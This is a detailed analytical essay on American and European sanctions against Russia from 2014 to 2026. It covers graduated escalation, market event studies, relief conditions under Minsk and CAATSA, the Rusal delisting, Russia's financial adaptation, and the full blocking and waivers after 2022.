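The logic is sound, because share prices reflect what investors expect. For example, a share might be worth 100 rubles, but only 90 if OFAC restricted the company. If a threat from Obama leads investors to put the chance of that at 60 percent, the price drops to 94. If OFAC then acts, the price drops another 4 rubles. The threat causes the larger fall, before any American bank has had to refuse a loan.

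The daily reports describe smaller losses. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Markets Absorb News of U.S. Sanctions With Minimal Losses* (2014) reports that the ruble was down just 0.6 percent against the dollar on the evening of 6 March, the day of Obama's first order. Shares fell less than 1 percent on 8 September, amid the EU's mixed messages. Two days are too few to refute a claim about the worst days of the year, but they show that some signals did little damage to Russian markets.

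Economists have tested part of the claim with event studies. They estimate how a share price would normally have moved over a few days, usually from the movement of the whole market, and treat the rest of the change, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news. If the estimate is a fall of 2 percent and the share falls 7 percent, the abnormal return is −5 percent.

*Announcements of Sanctions and the Russian Equity Market* applied this method to eight American and European sanctions that hit 14 companies listed in Moscow. Their shares lost a statistically significant 5.4 percent more than expected over seven trading days. *The Reaction of Russian Public Companies' Stock Prices to Sanctions Against Russia*, which covers the companies in Moscow's main share index from 2014 to 2016, found significant falls both when governments imposed sanctions and when they prolonged them.

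The results depend a good deal on the method. Over a 100-day window, for example, returns on certificates for Russian shares traded in Moscow and London rose after sanctions announcements. A window that long also reflects much other news, so the short-window results are probably a better guide to the sanctions' effect.

Neither event study tests whether threats did more damage than actions, because both use the dates of formal decisions. A proper test would also include the dates of threats and compare the two sets. The 5.4 percent fall shows that investors had not fully priced in the sanctions. They may have doubted the threats, or believed them without knowing which companies OFAC would choose.

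Even if Singh is right about the markets, a threat may frighten investors without worrying a president. Singh also acknowledged that signals lose their force when investors stop believing them, though he thought this had become a concern only by 2018. A commentary from the Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) at Columbia University made a related criticism of President Trump's first term, when many people doubted that he supported the sanctions at all.

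### The case against steps

Critics of gradual sanctions worry first that they give the target time to adjust. A company that expects to lose its foreign lenders next year can look for new ones now, and a government can build up reserves and prepare the public. An opinion article in The Japan Times warned in July 2014 that sanctioning companies like Rosneft could spur a major effort to route payments around the United States.

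Slow escalation may also look like weakness. David Kramer, a former American official, complained in May 2014 that the West was "far too reactive" and had let Putin set the agenda. In *The West Should Cripple Russia With Sanctions*, Kramer (2014) wanted the West to act before Russia's next move. The officials on the April call conceded that Putin's calculations had "not changed sufficiently", but they concluded that the pressure should keep rising steadily.

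The target can also learn where the next trigger is and stay just short of it. Harrell thought in 2015 that Russia might be doing this. He described a cycle in which Russia escalated to just below the point where it expected more sanctions, or as far as it thought would bring only manageable ones. It then calmed the fighting or opened new peace talks to keep the West from acting.

That description combines two different strategies. Russia's behavior before the May election fits the first, since it mostly avoided the one act that Obama and Merkel had named. In July and August it did things that predictably brought sanctions, which looks more like accepting a penalty it thought it could withstand. The ceasefires of September and February fit the pattern of calming things down under threat, but both also followed military successes, so Russia may have stopped because it had what it wanted for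 the moment. Harrell inferred a strategy from the timing and offered it cautiously.

A sender can try to prevent this by keeping its triggers vague, as the officials did in April. But a vague threat is also easier to abandon, and the target knows it. Of the warnings, Russia most clearly heeded the precise one about the election, but it did not cover the tanks that Russia sent in June.

The main statistical case for sudden sanctions comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which draws on 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000. Their advice is to "slam the hammer" instead of slowly turning a screw. They count sanctions as a success if the sender got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions made at least a modest contribution, which happened in 34 percent of cases. Successful sanctions were shorter and, on average, more costly to the target:

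| Goal of the sanctions | Average length, successes | Average length, failures | Average cost to target, successes | Average cost to target, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goals | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.3% of GNP | 1.6% of GNP |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 1.3 years | 6.1 years | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Other major changes, including giving up territory | 3.7 years | 9.8 years | 5.5% | 0.7% |

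The figures on length are weak evidence about pace because they measure how long sanctions lasted, not how quickly the sender imposed them. Success also shortens an episode, because a sender normally lifts its sanctions once it gets what it wants. If a sender tightened sanctions gradually and they worked after a year, the episode would count as a short, successful case.

The costs are more informative, but their implications differ for the two Western goals. Getting Crimea back would belong in the last row, where successful sanctions cost the target nearly eight times as much as failures. Restraining Russia in the Donbas, the eastern region where the separatists were fighting, is closer to the middle row, where the successes cost less. Most estimates put the loss from the 2014 sanctions at about 1 percent of output. That would be far too small for getting Crimea back, but typical of success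 at restraining Russia in the Donbas.

Russia was also an unusual target. In the median case, the sender's economy was nearly 105 times the size of the target's, so the sender could impose harsh sanctions at once without much risk to itself. Hufbauer and colleagues also recognize that decisive sanctions for an ambitious goal usually need many countries, which take time to assemble, though they cite the rapid United Nations sanctions on Iraq in 1990 as a notable exception. On their figures, success would have been unlikely even with a harsher start, because sanctions achieved something in only 19 percent of cases where relations were already hostile and in 28 percent of cases against autocracies.

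Their data are also least informative about threats. When a threat works, no sanctions are imposed, and their regression analysis dropped eleven cases in which the sender had only made threats, because the target had borne no measurable cost. Studies of imposed sanctions therefore miss the cases in which the target gave way early, which is when a gradual strategy works best. They also miss the bluffs that a target ignored without penalty. Singh's remark that "the best sanctions are never used" may be true, but these missing cases make it hard to check.

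*The Art of Sanctions*, by Richard Nephew, formerly the sanctions expert on the American team negotiating with Iran, treats sanctions as a contest between the pain they cause and the target's resolve to continue. This framework does not favor either fast or gradual pressure in principle. Raising pressure in steps can work if pain grows faster than resolve, but it fails if the target gets used to each step before the next arrives, and the sender may not notice. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary, Nephew advises senders to assess regularly whether sanctions are working and to prepare another strategy in case they are not.

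A country's resolve is hard to judge from outside. ChinaTalk's host quotes Jacob Lew, Obama's Treasury secretary, recalling that Russians used to tell him, "We survived Leningrad, we could survive this." That could be bravado, but if they meant it, sanctions that seemed severe in Washington might have caused far less pain than Moscow was prepared to take.

Fishman says in the interview that "Obama should have hit Russia much harder than he did in 2014". But he sympathizes with officials who had no playbook for an unexpected crisis, and he thinks the bigger mistake came after Russia agreed to Minsk II in February 2015, when the administration largely kept its existing sanctions in place but stopped adding to them. Obama threatened Putin with drastic sanctions over interference in the 2016 American election, and then imposed what Fishman calls "really minor" ones. Fishman thinks Putin could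 reasonably conclude that he had got away with annexing Crimea and that the consequences were acceptable.

This complaint is as much about the steps stopping as about how small they were. A threat to escalate has to stay credible through a pause, and the pause after Minsk II lasted for years.

### Whether the steps changed Russian policy

In *Not-So-Smart Sanctions*, Ashford counts Russia's continued hold on Crimea among the sanctions' failures and adds that Russian aggression only grew after the first round. That judgment is fair if the goal was to undo the annexation, but the demands of 29 July did not include that.

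The results on those demands were mixed. Russia dealt with Poroshenko as Ukraine's president, and the separatists did take part in talks. But the weapons kept coming, and the war in the Donbas continued. Remarks on the site of the Wilson Center, an American research institute, describe Russian forces in Ukraine and heavy equipment still crossing the border in the spring of 2015, weeks after Minsk II.

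The best evidence that the pressure had an effect is that Russia did not seriously disrupt the May election outside separatist-held areas, and that in early 2015 its forces and the separatists did not try to capture Mariupol. Mariupol is a strategic city on the road toward Crimea, and rockets from separatist territory had struck it in January. Harrell suggests that the threat of broader sanctions may have helped in both cases. He also thinks the sanctions of 12 September may have been one reason Russia supported the agreement of 19 September. They cannot explain the original ceasefire, which came a week before them, though the threat of them might.

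There are other explanations for each. An assault on Mariupol would have meant heavy losses, whatever the EU did. Ashford thinks it equally possible that Russia never wanted more than a slow-burning insurgency in Ukraine, in which case the sanctions had nothing to deter. Singh found it plausible that the costs had held Russia back, and cites the argument that Putin would otherwise have sent his forces to Kyiv or at least refused to negotiate in Minsk.

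Harrell became more pessimistic. In 2015 he called the record mixed and noted that sanctions on Iran had taken years to change its policy. In *The Goals of Sanctioning Russia*, Harrell (2019) wrote that sanctions had "broadly failed to deter" Russia.

In *Why Sanctions against Russia Can Still Make a Difference*, Nephew (2015) sets a lower standard for success. He argues that sanctions do not make countries give up strategic objectives. Even the exceptionally severe sanctions on Iran produced a compromise, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program but did not scrap it. By that standard, the sanctions on Russia could count as a partial success if Russia kept Crimea but stopped short of Mariupol, though one would still have to show that it stopped because of the sanctions.

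The winter of 2014–2015 comes closest to a test of heavier pressure. Falling oil prices made the sanctions much more damaging than anyone had planned, and Fishman says the Russian economy looked close to collapse. Russia nevertheless backed a new offensive in January and kept fighting for Debaltseve after agreeing to Minsk II. According to Fishman, the damage also frightened European leaders, who hurried to reach a settlement partly because they did not want to cause a Russian collapse.

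That is evidence against severe sanctions, but it is not conclusive. Most of the additional economic harm came from the fall in oil prices, which Russia could not have reversed by withdrawing from Ukraine. If the harm had come from severe sanctions with clear terms for relief, Russia could have eased it by meeting those terms.

Judging what the steps achieved would require knowing what Russia would have done under no sanctions, or under sudden ones. Singh's and Ashford's accounts both predict that Russia would stop in the Donbas, so we can't tell which is right from the fact that it did. Oil prices, Ukrainian resistance and Western diplomacy were also changing in the same months, which makes the effect of the sanctions hard to isolate. Russian records might one day show what Putin intended in August 2014 and February 2015, but they are much less likely to show how he would have responded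 if the West had cut off Sberbank in March 2014.

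## How the sanctions could be lifted and why they stayed

American officials wanted sanctions they could loosen as well as tighten. In a March 2016 speech, *Remarks of Secretary Lew on the Evolution of Sanctions*, Lew recalled that Obama had asked for pressure that could be "ratcheted up or down over time depending on Russia's behavior". The government raised the pressure in September 2014, and Congress did so again in 2017. But neither the United States nor the EU eased the main restrictions before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

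Reversibility is how far a government can undo a measure and its effects. Legal reversibility depends on who has the authority to end the measure and how fast they can do it. Political reversibility depends on whether they are willing to end it. Economic reversibility depends on whether trade and lending return afterwards. For example, a president might be able to end a ban with a signature but consider it too politically risky, or might end it and find that banks still refuse to lend.

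### Why a lending ban is easy to undo in law

Until 2017, the president could revoke the American directives without asking Congress, because they were issued under an executive order. OFAC could also lift the restrictions on a single company by removing it from the SSI List.

There was also nothing to give back, because the directives had not frozen any property.

Suppose a Russian bank has $100 million in New York. Under full blocking, the money stays frozen until OFAC releases it. If the government confiscates the money and spends it, a later government can only undo that by paying the bank from public funds. Under Directive 1, the bank can use its $100 million throughout. Once OFAC removes the bank from the list, an American fund can buy its next five-year bond the same day.

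Because old debt is exempt, investors who doubt that relief will last also have less to fear from a lending ban than from full blocking. Suppose OFAC had lifted the ban in 2016, a fund had bought a five-year VTB bond, and OFAC had restored the ban in 2017. Under rules like those of 2014, the restored ban would have covered only debt issued after it began, so the fund could have kept the bond and been repaid. If OFAC had fully blocked VTB instead, the fund would have needed permission to be repaid.

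The economic effects are harder to reverse. ExxonMobil could not have recovered the lost drilling seasons in the Kara Sea, and Yamal LNG would still have owed its Chinese lenders for 15 years. Lew described a similar difficulty with Iran. After the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions in January 2016, it had to explain to governments and businesses around the world what they could now do, because sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights remained in force. Nobody knows how quickly Western lenders would have returned to Russia, because the ban stayed.

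### Lew's case for relief

In his speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, Lew argued that sanctions, unlike fines, are meant to change future behavior rather than punish past behavior. A government that gets the change it wanted must therefore provide relief. Otherwise, Lew warned, "we undermine our own credibility", and sanctions become less useful for changing policy. In response, the Cato Institute, an American think tank, asked what incentive states have to change their behavior if they know that sanctions will stay regardless.

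Suppose the lending ban costs Russia $20 billion a year. Withdrawing from the Donbas would save Russia that money only if withdrawal ended the ban. If Russia expects the ban to continue either way, the ban may still weaken Russia, but it gives Russia no incentive to leave.

Lew's example was the Iran deal. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear program and kept to them, so the United States lifted the sanctions it had promised to lift. Trump weakened the example in May 2018 when he withdrew from the deal and reimposed the sanctions, which gave other governments a reason to doubt American promises of relief.

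Lew said briefly that Russia had made commitments in the Minsk agreements and that "if it keeps those commitments sanctions will be lifted." He did not offer Russia anything for keeping only some of them.

### One condition for all the relief

European leaders had set the same condition a year earlier. The EU's sectoral sanctions were due to expire in July 2015, and its governments disagreed about whether to renew them early or wait to see if the ceasefire held. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that Donald Tusk, who chaired the meetings of EU leaders, worked out a compromise with Merkel and French President François Hollande. The leaders put off formally renewing the sanctions but agreed on the condition for lifting them.

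In its conclusions of 20 March, the European Council (2015) agreed that the sanctions' duration should be "clearly linked to the complete implementation of the Minsk agreements", which was foreseen only by the end of the year. The leaders dealt with Crimea in a separate paragraph, so Russia did not have to return it to get these sanctions lifted.

Complete implementation was still a demanding condition. The agreements called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of Russian weapons and forces. Ukraine was to grant the separatist areas more autonomy, and would regain control of its border with Russia only at the end. Remarks from April 2015 in the Wilson Center's *Assessing U.S. Sanctions* call border control the most important step and explain that it came last because Russia insisted. They conclude that the sanctions had to stay in place at least until Ukraine regained that control.

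Russia could therefore have pulled back its tanks without getting any sanctions relief. It also could not meet the condition alone, because Ukraine had to take some of the steps. A dispute in the Ukrainian parliament over autonomy could have held up relief even if Russia had done everything asked of it.

To see the effect of a single condition, suppose the agreement has four steps and full relief is worth 8 points to Russia. The West can give all the relief at the end or a quarter of it after each step.

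| Step | Cost to Russia | Relief with a single condition | Relief in four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop shooting | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Withdraw heavy weapons | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Withdraw troops | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Return the border | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 8 |

If all the relief depends on a single condition, Russia would give up 9 points to gain 8, so it does nothing. If relief comes in parts, Russia takes the first three steps, because each one gains it 2 points and requires it to give up only 1. It then stops, and the West has only 2 points of relief left to offer for the border.

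This is one reason to hold out for everything. Another is that a target may be able to reverse its concessions faster than the sender can restore sanctions. Fried and O'Toole, who both helped run the American sanctions on Russia until early 2017, advise against exchanging small steps in *The New Russia Sanctions Law* (2017), because progress on the ground might be too easy to reverse and sanctions, once lifted, might not come back. Russia could have sent its tanks back across the border overnight, but the EU would have needed every member's consent to restore a restriction.

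Governments could have reduced that risk by suspending a restriction for a few months instead of repealing it. The restriction would then have returned automatically unless every member agreed to extend the suspension. Suspensions would not have solved the problem in the table, though, because Russia could still have stopped before the last step.

The EU renewed the whole set of sanctions every six months. Each renewal needed unanimity, so any government could legally have let them lapse by refusing. But renewing the old text was always easier than the alternatives. A government that refused would have ended all the sanctions at once and taken the blame alone, and lifting only a few would have required every member to agree on which ones.

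In June 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) renewed the sanctions with only one new sentence, which changed the expiry date in the 2014 decision to 31 July 2027. EU leaders chose 12 months instead of the usual six, according to Agence Europe's *At twenty-seven, Europeans decide to extend economic sanctions against Russia* (2026). The stated condition for lifting the sanctions is now much broader than implementing the Minsk agreements. The EU's diplomatic service announced in *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (EEAS, 2026) that the measures would stay for as long as Russia continued to violate fundamental rules of international law, including the ban on the use of force.

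### How Congress made relief harder

In 2017, the main worry in Washington was that the president would lift the sanctions too easily. Fried and O'Toole write that the new Trump administration had considered lifting them without getting anything in return. Congress passed CAATSA by large margins to prevent this, and Trump signed it on 2 August 2017.

The act (US Congress, *115th Congress Public Law 44*, 2017) wrote six of Obama's executive orders into statute, including the one that authorized the directives. It also shortened the maturity limits and extended Directive 4's ban on helping with certain oil projects to new projects anywhere in the world in which a listed company held at least 33 percent.

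The most important provision gave Congress time to review any easing. The procedure is set out in the US Code's *Title 22*:

1. The president must send Congress a report before he ends any of the sanctions, waives them for a particular person or company, or issues a license that significantly changes policy toward Russia. Routine licenses are exempt.
2. Congress has 30 days to review the report, or 60 if it arrives between 10 July and 7 September. The president may not act during that time unless Congress enacts a resolution of approval.
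3. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, the president must wait another 12 days.
4. If he vetoes that resolution, he must wait 10 days after the veto, while Congress can try to override it.
5. If the resolution becomes law, he may not go ahead.

The act made relief slower and politically riskier, but still possible. A president who reported on 1 March could ease a sanction on 31 March if Congress did nothing, while one who reported on 10 July would have to wait until 8 September. If Congress voted to block him, he could veto the measure and sustain the veto with the support of just over a third of either house, since an override takes two-thirds of each.

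Fried and O'Toole saw one significant advantage in this, which was that Russia had more reason to negotiate because it could no longer count on the United States to abandon the sanctions. But they warned that Congress had to make clear it would allow relief if Russia carried out the Minsk agreements, because changing the conditions would weaken or destroy American leverage.

Which effect is larger depends on the president. Russia cares about how much a withdrawal raises the chance of relief. Suppose Congress blocks all unearned relief, but also half of the relief Russia has earned.

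| | Chance of relief if Russia withdraws | Chance if it stays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient president, no review | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Lenient president, with review | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| Strict president, no review | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| Strict president, with review | 40% | 0% | 40 points |

Congressional review doubles Russia's incentive to withdraw if the president is lenient and might lift the sanctions without a withdrawal, and halves it if the president is strict and would lift them only in return for one. Congress wrote the act with a lenient president in mind, but the act also binds his successors.

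The act made one concession to partial progress. The president could waive new Ukraine-related sanctions on a person or company if he certified, among other things, that Russia was "taking steps" to implement Minsk. The waiver covered only the "initial application" of sanctions, so it could spare a company that OFAC was about to restrict but provided no way to release Sberbank or VTB, which were already restricted. Fried and O'Toole read the provision more broadly, as room for some easing in return for partial compliance.

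Fried and O'Toole also worried about individual listings. If Congress insisted on keeping someone on the SDN List after OFAC no longer had enough evidence, a court might strike the listing down and encourage challenges to others. If OFAC could not remove people who had changed their behavior, it would lose one of the main uses of a sanctions list. When Trump signed the act, he objected that several of its provisions overstepped Congress's constitutional role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Countering America’s Adversaries Through Sanctions Act*.

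Even a hostile Congress cannot always make a president impose the sanctions it passes. *Trump's Russia waiver draws instant bipartisan backlash* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump blocked sanctions on Russia in October 2026, the month after Congress approved them. *Trump's decision to waive Russian sanctions outrages Congress* (PBS News, 2026) adds that there was no sign of a quick countermove.

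### Rusal, blocked and released

The first major test of the review involved a company under much harsher sanctions than Sberbank. In April 2018, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2019), OFAC fully blocked seven Russian oligarchs and 12 of their companies. OFAC cited Russia's actions in Crimea and Syria and its cyberattacks. Those blocked included Oleg Deripaska and Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminum producers.

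OFAC listed Rusal because of its owner, Deripaska. According to Hansson (2019), a lawyer at Reed Smith, Deripaska controlled a holding company, En+, which controlled Rusal and a power company, EuroSibEnergo. OFAC blocked all three companies.

The price of aluminum jumped, and manufacturers far from Russia worried about their supplies. The Treasury had designed the 2014 sanctions to avoid such disruption. OFAC responded by issuing a series of general licenses that let anyone who met their terms continue certain business with the companies. One of these licenses gave the companies time to reorganize and was due to expire on 28 January 2019, according to Willkie's *Rusal and two other energy companies removed from SDN list* (2019).

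The terms for release included an end to Deripaska's control and a cut in his shareholding (En+ Group, 2019). OFAC said that independent directors, including Americans and Europeans, would hold the majority on the boards of En+ and Rusal (quoted in International Trade Insights, 2019). The companies also agreed to continuing audits and reports. Deripaska himself stayed on the SDN List.

The Treasury notified Congress on 19 December 2018 of its plan to take the three companies off the sanctions list. Members of both parties objected, and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin defended the plan to the House in a classified briefing. Mondaq (2019) reports that a resolution against the plan won a broad majority in the House but failed in the Senate. OFAC removed the companies from the list on 27 January 2019, 39 days after the notice and one day before the license ran out.

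### Why the freeze ended first

OFAC lifted its asset freeze on Rusal within ten months, while Sberbank and VTB stayed under lending bans, which should be easier to undo than a freeze. The review required by CAATSA cannot explain the difference, because it applied to both kinds of sanctions.

A better explanation is that Rusal could meet its condition and the banks could not. CAATSA lets the president lift sanctions on a person or company that has stopped the activity that led to the sanctions, or has taken significant verifiable steps toward stopping it, and has given reliable assurances about its future conduct. Deripaska could give up control of Rusal. Sberbank was on the SSI List because it was a large bank in Russia, and it could neither change that nor withdraw Russian troops from the Donbas.

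The United States also had more to gain from lifting the sanctions on Rusal than from lifting the 2014 sanctions. Manufacturers needed Rusal's aluminum, but few American companies lost much when VTB could no longer sell five-year bonds in New York. ExxonMobil was an exception, but one oil company was not enough to change the policy. The careful calibration of the 2014 sanctions probably helped keep them in place, because measures that do little harm to the country imposing them create little pressure there to end them.

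The expiring licenses forced the Treasury to keep revisiting the Rusal sanctions, which may have helped get them lifted. But a deadline is not enough by itself, since the EU faced one every six months and renewed its sanctions each time.

Releasing Rusal also required no judgment about Ukraine. The Treasury could point to a new board and Deripaska's smaller shareholding, and he was still under sanctions. Lifting the restrictions on Sberbank while Russian forces were in the Donbas would have looked like a concession to Putin. The Rusal case is therefore encouraging only for sanctions with a narrow aim. The sanctions on Rusal changed who controlled the aluminum company, but there is no sign that they changed Russia's conduct in Crimea or Syria, which OFAC had cited when it imposed them.

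Sanctions often last a long time when the target does not give in, and they can continue until the sender gives up or its goals change. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, failed sanctions lasted 8.4 years on average. The EU's sectoral sanctions passed that length in December 2022, ten months into the full-scale invasion, when European governments were adding restrictions and not discussing relief. The best opportunity to try partial relief was in the years just after Minsk II, but no government took it, so it is unknown whether Russia would have responded.

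## From partial restrictions to full blocking, 2022 to 2026

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. That day OFAC announced that Americans could not buy new shares in Sberbank or lend it money for more than 14 days. Both had already been illegal for more than four years, so the United States had to impose a different restriction to hurt Sberbank further.

An enforcer's remaining leverage is what it can still take away after its earlier steps. In February 2022, the remaining leverage against Sberbank included the bank's dollar accounts and its property in the West, but hardly any long-term lending.

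An enforcer that uses its leverage has less of it afterward. It can take a loan away only once, and the target may rearrange its business so that the next loss hurts less.

Suppose a Russian bank saves $30 million a year by borrowing in the West instead of at home, and earns $50 million a year from dollar payments. Full blocking would cost it $80 million a year. The United States bans only the loans, so it can still threaten the bank with a loss of $50 million a year. The bank then takes payments business that earns $20 million a year in dollars and moves it into yuan, where it earns $15 million. Full blocking would now cost the bank only $30 million a year. American leverage has fallen by $50 million, of which $20 million is due to the bank's adaptation. But the bank is $35 million a year worse off, because it lost $30 million to the loan ban and gave up $5 million to be safer.

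### What Russia did between 2014 and 2021

Russia as a whole adapted in much the same way. The earlier figures below come mostly from Hess (2019), who analyzed Russian debt for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The later ones are approximate and come from Russia's central bank.

| | Around 2014 | Just before the 2022 invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign debt, public and private | $716 billion | $480 billion |
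| Central bank reserves | $486 billion | $630 billion |
| Share of reserves in dollars | 44 percent (still, in March 2018) | 11 percent |
| Share of reserves in gold | 9.6 percent | 22 percent |
| Card payments on the national card, Mir | None | A quarter |
| Domestic bank messages on the national network | None | A fifth |

In February 2019, Putin announced that, for the first time, Russia's reserves covered all its foreign debt. Hess points out that the reserves and the state's savings funds had shrunk by $140 billion over the previous five years, but the debt had shrunk by more.

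Companies repaid much of that debt because they could not roll it over. Foreign corporate debt fell by 21 percent between 2013 and the end of 2015. Borrowing became harder both because of the lending bans and because two of the three main rating agencies downgraded Russia's government debt to junk in early 2015.

The changes to the reserves were deliberate. From 2017 the government saved most of its revenue from oil sold above about $40 a barrel. The central bank cut the dollar's share of its reserves from 44 to 22 percent between March and June 2018. OFAC had blocked Rusal that April. The finance ministry also changed the terms of its foreign bonds so that it could repay some of them in other currencies, including rubles.

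Russia created the card system in response to Visa and MasterCard's decision to stop serving Bank Rossiya and SMP Bank in March 2014. It set up its own processing company that year, and from 2015 the company also handled payments inside Russia on Visa and MasterCard cards. When the two firms left Russia in March 2022, their cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad but kept working in Russian shops.

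Russia's central bank also built a messaging network for banks after Western politicians proposed cutting the country off from SWIFT in 2014. It let Russian banks send each other payment instructions without SWIFT, but few foreign banks joined, so it was much less useful for foreign trade.

In Keerati's model, a second ban on foreign lending does less harm than the first. The first ban does most of its damage early, and the economy then settles into a state in which it depends less on foreign capital. Keerati concludes that Russia's lower foreign borrowing after 2014 left fewer firms to target in 2022. The first ban still reduces Russian households' welfare by about 1 percent in the model.

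This result covers only lending. A bank that has learned to manage without foreign bonds may be no better prepared to lose its dollar accounts.

Russia had protected its reserves against sanctions by the United States acting alone. By 2022 the central bank had few dollars left to freeze, but it kept about a third of its reserves in euros and some in pounds and yen. On 28 February OFAC banned Americans from all transactions with the Russian central bank, and Europe, Britain and Japan took similar steps. Together they froze about half of Russia's reserves, according to *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026), a paper by a Bank of Finland economist.

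### The firms of 2014 move up the steps

OFAC's *Publication of Financial Services Sectoral Determination and Directives* (2022) lists the lending ban of February 2022 as Directive 3 under Executive Order 14024, which President Biden had signed in April 2021. It is unrelated to the Directive 3 of 2014, which covered defense companies. The 2022 directive took effect on 26 March and barred Americans from dealing in new shares, or new debt with a maturity of more than 14 days, of 13 Russian companies and their property.

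OFAC had listed six of the 13 in 2014, and the new ban affected them very differently:

- For Sberbank, Gazprombank and Russian Agricultural Bank, the limits were the ones they already faced.
- For Gazprom Neft and Transneft, the maturity limit fell from 60 days to 14, and the ban on new shares was new.
- Gazprom had never been under an American debt limit, so it had the most to lose.

The more serious measure for Sberbank was a separate directive that required American banks to close its correspondent accounts within 30 days. The directive took effect on 26 March, and OFAC fully blocked the bank on 6 April. Sberbank had been under only the lending ban for more than seven years, and then lost its accounts and its American property within six weeks of the invasion.

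OFAC moved VEB and VTB straight from the lending ban to full blocking, without that intermediate step. The table shows when each company listed in 2014 was fully blocked.

| Company | Date OFAC fully blocked it |
|---|---|
| VEB | 22 February 2022 |
| VTB, which had absorbed Bank of Moscow | 24 February 2022 |
| Sberbank | 6 April 2022 |
| Rostec | 28 June 2022 |
| Gazprombank | 21 November 2024 |
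| Gazprom Neft, Surgutneftegas | 10 January 2025 |
| Rosneft, Lukoil | 22 October 2025 |
| Gazprom, Transneft, Novatek, Russian Agricultural Bank | Not blocked in these rounds |

The West generally waited longer to fully block Russian companies when doing so would cost it more. Gazprombank avoided full blocking for almost three years of war because, as Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Sanctions Gazprombank, Continues to Target Russian Financial Sector* (2024) explains, it had been the main channel for foreign payments for Russian gas since March 2022. Europe's dependence on Russian gas had also shaped the 2014 sanctions.

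When OFAC finally blocked Gazprombank, it also blocked more than 50 smaller banks and more than 40 securities registrars, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Sanctions Gazprombank and Further Limits Russia's Access to International Financial System* (2024). Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen called Gazprombank "Russia's largest remaining non-designated bank". Fried, who had recommended a full financial embargo on Russia's banks, wrote that this step was "getting close to that".

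The United States blocked the big oil producers last. In *Treasury Sanctions Major Russian Oil Companies*, the US Treasury said it was blocking Rosneft and Lukoil because of Russia's "lack of serious commitment to a peace process", and called for an immediate ceasefire. The risk to the world oil market had ruled out such a freeze in 2014. The Trump administration now accepted that risk, though it issued several licenses the same day to soften the effects.

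The announcement also threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned company even when no American is involved. For example, a Turkish bank that handles a large payment for Rosneft could lose its accounts in New York. This leverage depends on how much the bank values its dollar business, not on Rosneft's own ties to the West, most of which the United States had already cut. Russia therefore cannot remove it by paying off debt or buying gold.

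### Licenses and waivers in late 2026

A year after blocking the oil companies, the United States was easing some of the sanctions, although Russia had not ended the war.

The largest concession came on 9 October 2026, when OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026) authorized the sale, delivery and import of Russian diesel until 7 April 2027. The license suspends prohibitions under both the 2014 sanctions and the newer ones, and it does not exclude diesel from blocked companies. An American importer can therefore buy Rosneft's diesel, which would have been illegal a week earlier.

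Trump announced the arrangement after a call with Putin. According to Ship & Bunker's *US Lifts Sanctions on Russian Diesel for Six Months After Trump-Putin Call*, Russia is to release up to 4.8 million metric tons of diesel, and European and British bans remain in force. Hürriyet Daily News' *US eases Russian diesel sanctions after Trump-Putin deal* reports that 3 million of those tons depend on the condition of Russia's refineries.

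Russia got this relief for supplying fuel. Anderson (2026), in *Dissecting Trump's Deal for Russian Diesel*, links the deal to the midterm elections that November and to a jump in diesel prices that was widely blamed on the war with Iran. The Treasury had blocked Rosneft to get a ceasefire and then eased the restrictions without one. If Russia learns that high fuel prices can win it relief, it has less reason to think it must withdraw to get relief.

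Lukoil's relief is narrower and mainly protects people outside Russia. OFAC's *General License No. 128D* (2026) lets Lukoil's service stations abroad keep operating until 24 April 2027, but they may not send money to Russia. OFAC has also allowed talks on the sale of Lukoil's foreign assets, and Kommersant's *Минфин США продлил разрешение на переговоры о продаже зарубежных активов ЛУКОЙЛа* (2026) reports that OFAC extended this permission from 21 November to 19 December 2026. As with Rusal in 2018, OFAC imposed a full freeze and then had to decide piece by piece what to exempt. A government that starts with a full freeze may still have to calibrate its response later.

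Congress meanwhile tried to add pressure. The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which Trump signed in September 2026, was to impose new sanctions on 18 October. It also allowed the president to waive them if he first sent Congress an explanation. MLex's *US hits the brakes on Russia sanctions law, waiving tariffs, enforcement* lists what he waived two days before the deadline:

- a 500 percent tariff on Russian goods;
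- a 100 percent tariff on the largest buyers of Russian oil;
- sanctions on Russian leaders, leading banks and state-owned companies.

Grozoubinski (2026), in *The Russian Sanctions Trump just Cancelled*, reviewed the act section by section and concluded that Trump had waived every part that "actually did anything". The waiver also removed the most obvious way to toughen sanctions on Gazprom, Transneft, Novatek and Russian Agricultural Bank, the four firms targeted in 2014 that OFAC had left under partial restrictions.

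In principle, the United States still has considerable leverage, because it could block those four firms or punish the buyers of Russian oil. Europe has some too, since Simola calculates that goods making up 40 percent of the EU's pre-invasion trade with Russia are still not under sanctions, although the amounts traded are now fairly small. But the October waiver makes American threats of further sanctions harder to believe.

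### What the stronger measures achieved

Simola finds that sanctions greatly reduced Russia's access to foreign money. By the end of 2024, the Russian government's foreign debt was 70 percent lower than at the end of 2021. Other foreign lending and investment also collapsed, and countries that had not imposed sanctions did not replace it. Sanctioned banks found international payments very expensive or almost impossible to make. Early evidence suggests that blocking Rosneft and Lukoil reduced both the volume and the price of Russia's oil exports, whereas earlier oil sanctions had mainly lowered the price.

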